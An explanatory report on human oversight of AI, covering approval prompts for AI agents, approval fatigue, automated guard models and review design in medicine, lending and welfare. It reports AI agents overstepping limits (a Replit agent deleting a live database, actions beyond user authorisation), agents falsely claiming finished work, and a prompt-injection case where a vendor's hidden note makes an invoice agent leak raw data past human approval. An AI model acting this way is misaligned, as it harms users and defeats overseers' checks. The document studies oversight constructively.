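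A limit set in advance works only while the facts it was based on remain true. Just Security describes a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the commander's decision still covers an attack on a single tank, perhaps now parked beside a house. Requiring new approval before the attack would settle the matter, but only if the drones can still reach the commander. Armies want weapons that work when the enemy jams their radios, and Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia has deployed such a weapon.

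## Can people supervise AI agents by approving their actions?

Unlike a car in traffic, an AI agent can usually wait before it sends an email or deletes a file, so its maker can have it stop and ask a person for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 agent products did this as of April 2026.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains how approval works when a user connects ChatGPT to an email account or another app. On the strictest setting, ChatGPT asks before it reads or changes anything. Looser settings let it read, take low-risk actions, or do everything without asking. Actions that may need approval include sending a message, deleting a file, changing who can see a document and buying something. A card names the app and describes the proposed action, and the user can decline, allow it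 once or, in some cases, always allow actions of this kind. OpenAI does not offer "always allow" for actions that need extra safety review or on accounts managed by an employer.

Other companies require approval for similar actions. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* says its agent asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, originally asked before running a command or changing a file. A user's rejection can be ambiguous, because the agent may look for another way to do the same thing. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend letting users specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach.

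### Why an agent is harder to check than a score

An agent may make dozens of requests during a task, and each prompt usually shows only the next step, whereas a recruiter checking a score has one output and one file to compare it with. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request gives no sign that it breaks the user's rule.

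Hossain and colleagues tested whether better approval prompts would help. They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, and half of the requests were unsafe. People who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps approved 32.5%. Another group saw the same facts organised around the action's consequence, with a sentence explaining, for example, that an attachment came from raw invoice rows. This group approved 24.2%, though the difference between the last two groups could be due to chance.

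The median decision took 33 seconds with the consequence summary and 16 seconds with the conventional prompt, so a hundred decisions would take about 55 minutes instead of 27. People also refused more of the safe requests (*f*), 14% instead of 8%. The share of unsafe requests they refused (*c*) rose from 45% to 76%, but because *f* rose in proportion, approval would still reduce the number of errors only if more than about 16% of requests were unsafe. Agents probably propose unsafe actions much less often than that. If 1% of requests were unsafe, either prompt would reduce total harm only if an unsafe action was at least 18 times as bad as a needless refusal. A leaked customer database easily meets that condition, but a misplaced file may not.

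Some approval prompts are hard to judge however long the user looks at them. A request to run a script called setup.py, for example, looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which gives this example, analysed 290 reports of problems and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them and automatic approval to 80.

Agents also produce work faster than people can read it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 69% of whom agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents wrote. A user who can't read everything may rely on the agent's summary, but 41% of the developers often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. Google DeepMind also expects attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to mislead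 human reviewers, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Hossain and colleagues' design uses a separate program to record what the agent does instead of relying on the agent's own account.

The person who approves an agent's actions is usually also the person who wants the task finished, so checking carefully delays their own work. This may be why developers who review code carefully are not especially careful when approving actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the code would not reveal that an agent had read a password file while working.

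Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many problems they heard of and how many actions they approved. These are volunteers' reports of their own habits, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

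Human review can still stop an agent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a human reviewer who refused a harmful code change that an agent proposed during testing.

### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and the company's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Neither figure proves that people were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, so they were willing to disagree with it. But some may have rejected a plan because they preferred another approach, not because they noticed a danger.

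Approval fatigue is the habit of approving prompts without much thought after seeing too many of them. To test whether people were checking, Anthropic had a research firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. People who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which could explain part of this drop.

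The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something, so developers may be more careful in practice. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was promoting an automatic alternative. Even so, the testers caught only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, so developers could catch three times as many and still miss most of them.

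Many users stop answering approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). Salerno and colleagues warn designers that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference.

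Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop. Anthropic interprets the higher rate as a change from approving each action to watching and intervening when necessary, which would make the user an operator rather than a reviewer. But the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing information or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The figures show that experienced users still pay some attention, but not whether they notice dangerous actions in time.

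### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents wears down the abilities needed to supervise them ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They base the argument on a review of other people's research rather than a new experiment.

Research directly supports parts of the argument. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers also became less familiar with the code they had to review. Research outside software has linked heavy use of automation to weaker vigilance, critical thinking and skill.

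The claim that supervision causes a lasting decline is an inference from this evidence. Most of the research on lost skill concerns people who let AI do their work, not people who supervise it. Users of agents do both, so the inference is reasonable for them, but it is weaker for reviewers who still do the underlying work themselves. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test fits the argument, but it happened within single sessions, so a break might have reversed it. Researchers could test for a lasting decline by planting dangerous requests in the same users' sessions over many months.

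Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop. A tired user approves plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. If the developer treats these approvals as signs of success and trains the agent on them, the agent will produce more such plans, and users will check them even less. They do not document a case of this happening. Their best evidence is the indirect finding that people tend to prefer chatbots that flatter them.

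Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents the way they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine only returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions while keeping track of a long plan. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The rise in interruptions suggests some adaptation, but nobody has shown that it makes up for the fall in manual approvals.

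### Approving less, but better

If reviewers' attention is limited, asking them about fewer actions might improve each decision. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five requests a day with one that sends 500. After 300 harmless requests, the second reviewer may approve a malicious one out of habit. This argument is based on modelling rather than a study of reviewers.

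In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested three ways of asking users for permission. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

| How people supervised the assistant | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
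|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18 | 60% |
| Approved only actions that a language model flagged | 10 | 54% |
| Set rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

People in the last group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later, so assignment was not fully random, and the gap between the last two rows was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Some approvals may have been sensible, since most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. The people who saw only flagged actions did no better than those who saw all 18, but the sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which was probably too short for fatigue to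 matter.

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one that people seem to take more seriously. The developers in Wu and colleagues' study most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a poor approach (54%), and plan approval suits both problems. Only 34% mentioned a risky command. But someone reviewing a plan can't see what the agent will come across later. The invoice agent could have presented a good plan before it read the vendor's note.

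Limits on permissions work even when nobody is paying attention. An agent without access to a payment account can't spend from it, and Anthropic says a rule forbidding an action in Claude Code applies even when the user has turned off all prompts. But the limits have to be narrow, and Wang and colleagues point out that they tend to widen as users click "always allow". In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to settings that gave it write access to real data during development work. Narrow limits also get in the way of legitimate tasks, and they would not have stopped the invoice agent, which needed access to both the invoices and the auditor.

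Making actions reversible lets people check them afterwards. In its automatic mode, Claude Code can edit files within a project without asking, because developers can review the changes and restore earlier versions. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents using its models were irreversible. If only those needed approval, a thousand actions would produce about eight prompts. However, Claude itself classified the actions, and an action that can be undone may still do damage first, for example by disclosing a secret, which nobody can undo.

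Automated screening tries to identify the risky actions. Wang and colleagues wrote that no product they examined had adopted it, but Claude Code's auto mode now does something similar. It automatically allows actions on a safe list, such as reading files, and most edits within the project. A language model checks the rest. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to take over the approvals. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, so these users are now "on the loop" for most actions, meaning they can intervene but don't approve each one.

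Wang and colleagues object that an attack that fools the agent might also fool a model guarding it. Anthropic reduces this risk by showing the guard model only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It leaves out the agent's explanations, which could be persuasive but wrong, and the web pages and files where an attacker might hide instructions.

In Anthropic's early tests, the check blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

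The check still did far better than the 1,053 testers, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands the check missed, so also requiring their approval would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%. Anthropic nevertheless recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Auto mode doesn't send anyone the actions it wrongly allows. Similarly, the AI in the Swedish breast-screening trial assigned a second reader only to examinations it considered high-risk.

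Auto mode's checks are also narrower than those of most reviewers in medicine, lending or hiring. It looks for actions that are destructive, leak information or exceed what the user authorised. It would let an agent write an unfair loan refusal and save it in the right folder, so the bank would still need someone to review the refusal itself.

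## Which designs make human review work better?

A design can improve review by raising *c*, the share of the AI's wrong outputs that reviewers correct, or by lowering *f*, the share of its right outputs that they make wrong. Some designs raise both, and many take extra time, so a design that helps reviewers catch more errors isn't necessarily better.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

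An obvious remedy for anchoring is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a term for designs that interrupt quick acceptance and make people think. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing on 199 online workers, who had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals and choose a replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the simple designs, people saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. In the forcing designs, they saw it only after answering, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button, depending on the design.

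| Share who found the right ingredient | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of AI errors that people corrected, although they still did much worse on those meals than people who had never seen a suggestion. The percentages imply that they also rejected more of the AI's correct suggestions, which lowered their accuracy on the meals it got right from about 72% to 67%. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out and overall accuracy hardly changed. If the AI had been wrong on only 5% of the meals and people had behaved the same way, forcing would have prevented about one error per hundred meals and added almost five. On these figures, forcing suits a system that errs often, or one whose errors do much more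 harm than the reviewer's own.

The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an employer who let staff choose their favourite design might get the least protective one. The forcing designs mostly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements about violence, particularly among people who don't enjoy such work.

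Results from online workers may also not apply to professionals. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly and lose nothing if their answers are wrong. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that did and did not find automation bias, and found much weaker evidence of it when experts did tasks from their own jobs.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors do better when they answer before consulting the model, and found no clear benefit. The trial gave 70 American physicians a customised version of GPT-4 and the same written cases that Goh and colleagues had used. The doctor and the model each assessed the case, and the model then compared the two assessments and criticised both. Doctors who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the model. Those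 who could use the model from the start scored 85%. The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance, but the second group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The model alone scored about 87%, so doctors usually did well to follow it, and the trial provides little evidence about which order protects them better when the advice is wrong.

The answer-first design had a fault because the model saw the doctor's answers before giving its own, and instructing it to assess the case independently did not work. All three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the model's list in 48% of these cases, compared with 3% when the model had not seen them. A second opinion that copies the first is of little use, so software could send the model only the patient's details and add the doctor's answer after the model has replied.

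People can also become attached to their own first answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 people who had rated their confidence from one to five. Each extra point of confidence cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 42%. This helps if confident people are usually right. But the dermatologists in Küper's experiment, who also answered first, rarely switched even when the AI was right and they were wrong.

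The main drawback of answering first is that the reviewer does the whole task herself, so the AI saves her little or no time. German breast screening uses a less time-consuming variant. If a radiologist records a mammogram as normal but the software rates it highly suspicious, the software prompts her to look again. In the nationwide study, these second looks led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Patients may also prefer that the doctor answer first. In an experiment with imagined consultations, *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found that people's dislike of AI-supported diagnosis disappeared if the doctor reached her own view before looking at the AI's output.

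### Confidence scores

Confidence scores are meant to show reviewers which outputs need more attention, but they have had mixed results. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, a message giving the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain made no significant difference. In a later trial, traffic-light ratings helped the physicians who saw them, but no score can help if it stays high when the AI is wrong.

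How an AI system words its answers may matter too. A review by Microsoft (2024) of about 50 papers on generative AI reported that people relied less on wrong answers when the system expressed uncertainty in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but…", or criticised its own answer. These results predate current models, and a developer would have to check that a newer model sounds unsure mainly when it is likely to be wrong, because hedging every answer would not help reviewers decide which ones to question.

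### Why explanations often fail

An explanation can give the reasons for an answer without helping the reviewer find out whether the answer is right. If software recommends refusing a loan and lists "short credit history" as the main reason, the loan officer learns what influenced the score but not whether this applicant would repay. The reason may only make the recommendation look more careful.

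In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. When the AI's recommendation was wrong, an easily understood explanation made their choices significantly less accurate. Explanations also tend to describe how a system handles ordinary cases, but reviewers most need help with unusual ones.

Explanations work better if they make checking easier than doing the task from scratch. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under that condition. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* is consistent with this. In one of its two experiments, 264 people had to find the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. An AI suggested an answer with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. Partial explanations, meant to make people think for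 themselves, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation. Full explanations, which let people see the whole route and add up its length, reduced it more.

Many high-risk decisions can't be checked the way a route can, by adding it up. The closest substitute is often a link from each claim to its evidence, such as the payslip behind an income figure, though this won't reveal evidence the AI left out. EDPS also mentions a more radical option favoured by many researchers, which is to use simple models for high-stakes decisions, such as short decision trees, where a reviewer can follow every step. Simple models may be less accurate, and a decision tree can't read a medical history or a letter.

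The screen should also make it as easy to reject an output as to approve it. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one if the correction took extra effort. Many organisations create this problem by accident when they ask reviewers to justify every override but let them approve with one click. They could instead ask for a short reason in both cases, or fill in the case number and other routine details automatically.

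### Two independent reviewers

A second reviewer, which the EU requires for some uses of face recognition, can catch what the first one misses. The EDPS says the two can work in sequence, with the second checking the first one's decision, or in parallel. Working in sequence suits decisions that need discussion, but the second reviewer may defer to the first, just as the first may have deferred to the AI. Working in parallel avoids this because neither reviewer knows what the other decided.

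Even parallel reviewers tend to make some of the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses 40% of the AI's errors. If their misses were unrelated, only 16% of the errors would get past both reviewers. But suppose half of the errors are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of those, while the other half are hard and each misses 70%. Each still misses 40% overall, but 25% of the errors get past both, even if their misses are unrelated within each group.

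When two people review each AI output, the organisation has to decide what happens if they disagree. If either reviewer can override the AI alone, two people who each wrongly override 2% of correct outputs may together spoil almost 4%. A third person can settle disagreements, as in breast screening. But *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, on AI and human readers of eye photographs, points out that this corrects an AI error only if the human readers do not share it, since otherwise nobody disagrees. Hiding the AI's answer from one of the two reviewers could make shared errors rarer.

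Two reviewers cost about twice as much as one. For routine decisions, an organisation might do better to give one reviewer twice as much time, unless the main problem is personal bias or misconduct, which more time won't fix.

### Referring only some cases

Under deferral, the system decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a person. Let *p* be the AI's chance of error on a particular case, *h* the person's chance of error, *C* the cost of an error and *r* the cost of a review. It is worth referring the case if

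*pC* > *hC* + *r*,

which is the same as

*p* > *h* + *r*/*C*.

Suppose an insurer uses AI to decide claims. A wrong decision costs $1,000, a human reviewer is wrong 3% of the time, and each review costs $20. Human review then costs an average of $50 per claim, $30 for errors and $20 for the reviewer's time. The AI's decision costs more than that on average when its chance of error is above 5%, so the insurer should refer those claims to the reviewer. If the AI has an 8% chance of error, its decision would cost $80 on average, so referring the claim saves $30. If the chance is 2%, its decision would cost only $20, so referring the claim wastes $30.

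The threshold depends on the cost of a wrong decision. If that cost is $10,000, the insurer should refer claims where the AI's chance of error is above 3.2%, and if it is $100, only those above 23%. The threshold never falls below the reviewer's own error rate, however high the stakes, because under this rule the reviewer replaces the AI rather than improving on its answer. The rule also leaves out reasons for human review other than accuracy, such as a claimant's wish for a hearing. The cost of a wrong decision should include the claimant's losses as well as the insurer's, or the AI will decide too many of the claims where a mistake hurts the claimant.

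The insurer must also use the reviewer's error rate on the claims she actually receives, because claims that confuse the AI often confuse people too. If she is wrong on 10% of those claims, the insurer should refer a claim only if the AI's chance of error is above 12%.

All of this requires the system's confidence to be well calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the cases where it reports a 2% chance of error really are wrong. Suppose it reports 2% for 10,000 claims but is wrong on 8% of them. It will decide them all itself, at a cost of $800,000, when human decisions would have cost $500,000. Reviewers won't notice, because they never see these claims. To detect the problem, the insurer has to check a random sample of the claims the AI decided. A sample of 200 should contain about 4 errors if the true error rate is 2% and about 16 if it is 8%.

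A system can be well calibrated on average and still overconfident about a particular group, or about cases unlike those in its training data. Another flawed assumption EDPS lists is that systems will hand over unusual cases. A system may fail to detect that a case is unusual, or may register high uncertainty and proceed anyway because nobody built a way to refer the case. A fixed rule can flag cases regardless of the system's confidence. EDPS suggests, for example, that a welfare system should alert an official when someone's declared income conflicts with other records.

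The best-known test of deferral in medical imaging is of CoDoC, a system published in 2023 by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere. CoDoC learns from past cases which range of an AI's scores should send a case to a doctor. On records from British breast screening, it reduced false alarms by 25% compared with two readers and an arbitrator, without missing more cancers, and would have cut clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial AI systems tested, so the benefit depended partly on the AI. In 2020 research on breast cancer in lymph nodes, Wilder and others trained a model to be most accurate where pathologists were weakest and to learn when to defer to them.

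CoDoC's results came from past records, where the doctors' readings were already known. In practice, doctors who received only the difficult cases might read them differently. The Swedish breast-screening trial doesn't settle this, because a radiologist still read every mammogram.

### Planting known errors

Airports use threat image projection to measure whether screeners are still paying attention. The software adds a picture of a fictional weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag at unpredictable times. The screener then learns whether she found it. The added images also make targets less rare. EDPS recommends the technique for overseeing AI but gives no figures for how much it improves detection.

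An employer could plant wrong AI outputs among real ones in the same way. In its guide to human oversight under the AI Act, Spain's AI supervisory agency recommends a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs, but only for testing and training (AESIA, 2025). The agency warns that doing this in live use could lead to real errors, and gives the example of a wrong insulin dose that a doctor is supposed to reject. If the doctor approved it and the software failed to intervene, a patient might inject it.

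That objection is strong when the planted error concerns a real person, but weaker when the whole case is fictional, like the weapon in the suitcase, because the software can cancel the decision before it takes effect. A bank could add an invented applicant to a loan officer's queue with little risk. Tests outside live work are safer, but people who know they are being tested may pay more attention than usual.

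Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Reviewers may learn to spot an invented applicant whose address doesn't exist while missing the subtle mistakes the system makes. Errors found in earlier audits are a better choice. Each planted case takes as long to review as a real one, so adding ten to a daily queue of 500 uses about 2% of the reviewer's day.

### Time, training and permission to disagree

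Reviewers need enough time for each case, even with a good interface. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers, or just under 15 seconds each. The experts often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for mistakes where they knew the AI was weak, or to concentrate on borderline grades. They also wanted a clear role, a meaningful contribution to the grading and contact with other reviewers. The study used small workshops to learn what reviewers want, and did not test whether providing it would help them catch more errors.

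Time pressure can make reviewers' errors larger without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images had a time limit. The experts abandoned a correct first judgement after wrong advice about 7% of the time, with or without the limit. But under time pressure they moved closer to the AI's estimates, and their answers were further from the truth when bad advice misled them.

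The European Data Protection Supervisor's 2025 report treats reviewers' working conditions as part of the safeguard. Its recommendations, which are not legally binding, cover both reviewers and their organisations.

| Area | What EDPS recommends |
|---|---|
| Employer | Stable jobs and healthy hours, enough time for each case, training, no fear of consequences for overriding, and no scapegoating when the system fails |
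| System | Understandable outputs, confidence scores, a clear interface, and safeguards that stop the system from working outside its limits |
| Reviewer | Knowledge of the field, and a commitment to preventing harm |
| Checks on review | External audits, representative samples, second reviewers, tests of attention, and feedback from the people affected |

Training should include practice in responding to cases where the system was wrong. The EDPS cites research in which seeing a system fail during training reduced automation bias. The trial in Pakistan suggests that general lessons about AI may not be enough. Reviewers also need to know whether a missed problem or a false alarm is worse in their job, and what counts as a good decision when there is no objectively right answer.

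Reviewers can have formal authority to change an algorithm's decisions but little practical ability to use it, as happened in Poland. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they could get. Advisers could change a person's group, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

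Targets can have the same effect as a ban. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices when the two did not match. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says that staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but that many processed them without proper review because managers rewarded volume over accuracy. More training would not have solved this, because employees who checked each notice carefully would have missed their targets.

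Penalties for overriding the AI can make rubber-stamping the safest choice for a reviewer. Suppose she is 70% sure that the AI is wrong. If she overrides it, there is a 30% chance that she is wrong and has to explain herself, whereas if she approves a mistake, her manager blames the software. An employer that wants her to use her judgement should examine mistaken approvals and mistaken overrides in the same way, first asking whether she had enough time and information. It can excuse honest mistakes and still act against a reviewer who never opens a file.

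### Institutionalised distrust

Johann Laux, a co-author of two papers discussed earlier, goes beyond the individual workplace. In 2023 he proposed "institutionalised distrust", an idea he took from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka. Democracies hold elections and keep courts independent partly because they assume that people in power may fail or serve themselves, and these checks give citizens a reason to trust the government. Laux argues that governments should design human oversight with the same suspicion of the overseers. EDPS sets out his six principles:

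- **Justification:** organisations must explain in detail why they need the system and what they expect it to achieve.
- **Periodic mandates:** overseers serve for limited terms or rotate, so that they don't grow too close to the organisation.
- **Collective decisions:** several people or bodies share the oversight, which limits the effect of one person's bias.
- **Limited competence:** each overseeing institution has a narrow remit, so that none can control the whole process.
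- **Accountability:** people can challenge decisions and oversight failures in court.
- **Transparency:** organisations disclose how oversight works, whether it is real or symbolic, whether the overseers use AI themselves, and how well they perform in tests.

Under these principles, a welfare department that bought software would not be the only judge of whether its own staff check it properly. This would help because most of the designs above rely on the employer wanting reviewers to find errors, and the managers in the Polish and Robodebt cases apparently did not want that.

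The proposal has drawbacks. Rotation removes people just as they learn how the system fails, so it suits auditors and review panels better than radiologists. Shared responsibility can leave each person expecting another to act. EDPS warns that these arrangements might not work in an organisation whose unwritten norms are biased, because a panel of like-minded people may repeat the same bias. Laux says that his principles would not guarantee risk-free AI and offers them as a framework for local arrangements. Researchers have tested some of the components, such as group decisions, but none of the evidence here tests the whole scheme.

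### How to tell whether review is real

An organisation needs to record what the AI proposed and what the reviewer finally did, as AESIA recommends. If reviewers answer before seeing the AI's proposal, the record should include that first answer too. The organisation can then count how often the AI's advice turned a wrong answer into a right one, and how often it did the reverse. In Everett and colleagues' trial, consulting the model after answering improved doctors' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

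For numerical judgements, researchers use the weight of advice:

(final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer).

The weight a reviewer gives to advice is how far she moves from her first estimate towards it, from 0 if she ignores it to 1 if she adopts it completely. If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study of cancer risk in which family doctors moved 54%. Neither figure is good or bad in itself, because a skilled reviewer should give good advice a high weight and bad advice a low one, and an average over all cases can hide whether she does.

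The rate at which reviewers override an AI system doesn't measure how well they review, because good and bad reviewers can override it equally often. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. If that figure rose to 98%, the tool might have improved, or officers might have stopped checking its recommendations.

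To learn whether the overrides were correct, someone has to establish the right answer for a random sample of cases, including those the reviewer approved. This produces estimates of both *c* and *f*, but it takes a large sample. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, an audit of 400 will contain only about 20 AI errors. If reviewers corrected 12 of them, the best estimate of *c* is 60%, but the true value could plausibly be between about 36% and 81%. Planting 200 known errors across a department would narrow that range to about 53% to 67%. The audit is still necessary because planted errors do not show how often real errors occur or how many right outputs reviewers spoil.

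Where nobody can establish the right answer, auditors can ask experts to judge the same files without seeing the AI's output or the reviewer's decision. Agreement with the experts is weaker evidence that the reviewer was right than a test result such as a biopsy, since the experts may share the reviewer's biases. Complaints and appeals can reveal problems that none of the professionals noticed, although people who don't know a decision was wrong won't complain.

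An organisation can easily record how long a reviewer spends on each case and which documents they open. These records can't prove that a review was careful, but the organisation can use them to decide which reviewers to audit first, and then check whether those reviewers' decisions were right.

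## What happens to review as people come to trust AI?

An audit shows how well a reviewer worked in the months it covered. A year later, she may work differently after seeing thousands of correct outputs or one embarrassing mistake. To study such changes, researchers distinguish between trust, reliance and trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the system will be right. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a recommendation without checking it. Trustworthiness is how reliable the system is.

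Because a system's reliability varies from case to case, calibrated trust must vary too. Suppose head-scan software is right on 98% of scans from a hospital's old scanner but only 85% of those from a new one. A radiologist who accepts its answers equally readily for both scanners trusts it too much on the new one. If a run of false alarms on scans from the new scanner leads her to ignore the software, she trusts it too little on the old one. A questionnaire about her general trust in the software would not detect either problem.

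People also rely on advice they don't much trust. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, nurses and physicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they had rated them about 0.8 points lower than the right ones on a seven-point scale before anyone told them which were wrong. Staff who report healthy scepticism in a hospital survey could therefore still approve bad advice.

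### How trust rises and falls

People seem to learn how far to trust an AI system only if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. Depending on the group, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the always-right assistant 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%.

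Participants relied heavily on the assistants from the beginning, rather than slowly coming to trust them, and relied on them less only after evidence of mistakes. In the one experiment that compared AI with human advisers, they followed the AI more often (83% against 65%). But the questions were hard enough that students in a pilot got only 47% right, and the researchers had told the assistants which answer to argue for. A reviewer with good evidence should do better than these participants did.

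A reviewer who gets no feedback knows only about the errors she catches. Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of cases and she catches 60% of its errors. She sees three errors in every hundred cases. If her attention slips and she catches only 20%, she sees one. The system now seems three times as reliable although it hasn't changed, which gives her a reason to pay even less attention.

Errors that people notice can reduce trust sharply. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a paper on robots that fail, cites research in which trust fell most after the first failure and less after later ones. It also describes an experiment in which people's trust in a robot grew over several sessions even though its error rate stayed the same. People seem to get used to familiar mistakes more easily than to unpredictable ones. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026)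 cites a study in which later corrections restored some of the trust lost after an obvious error.

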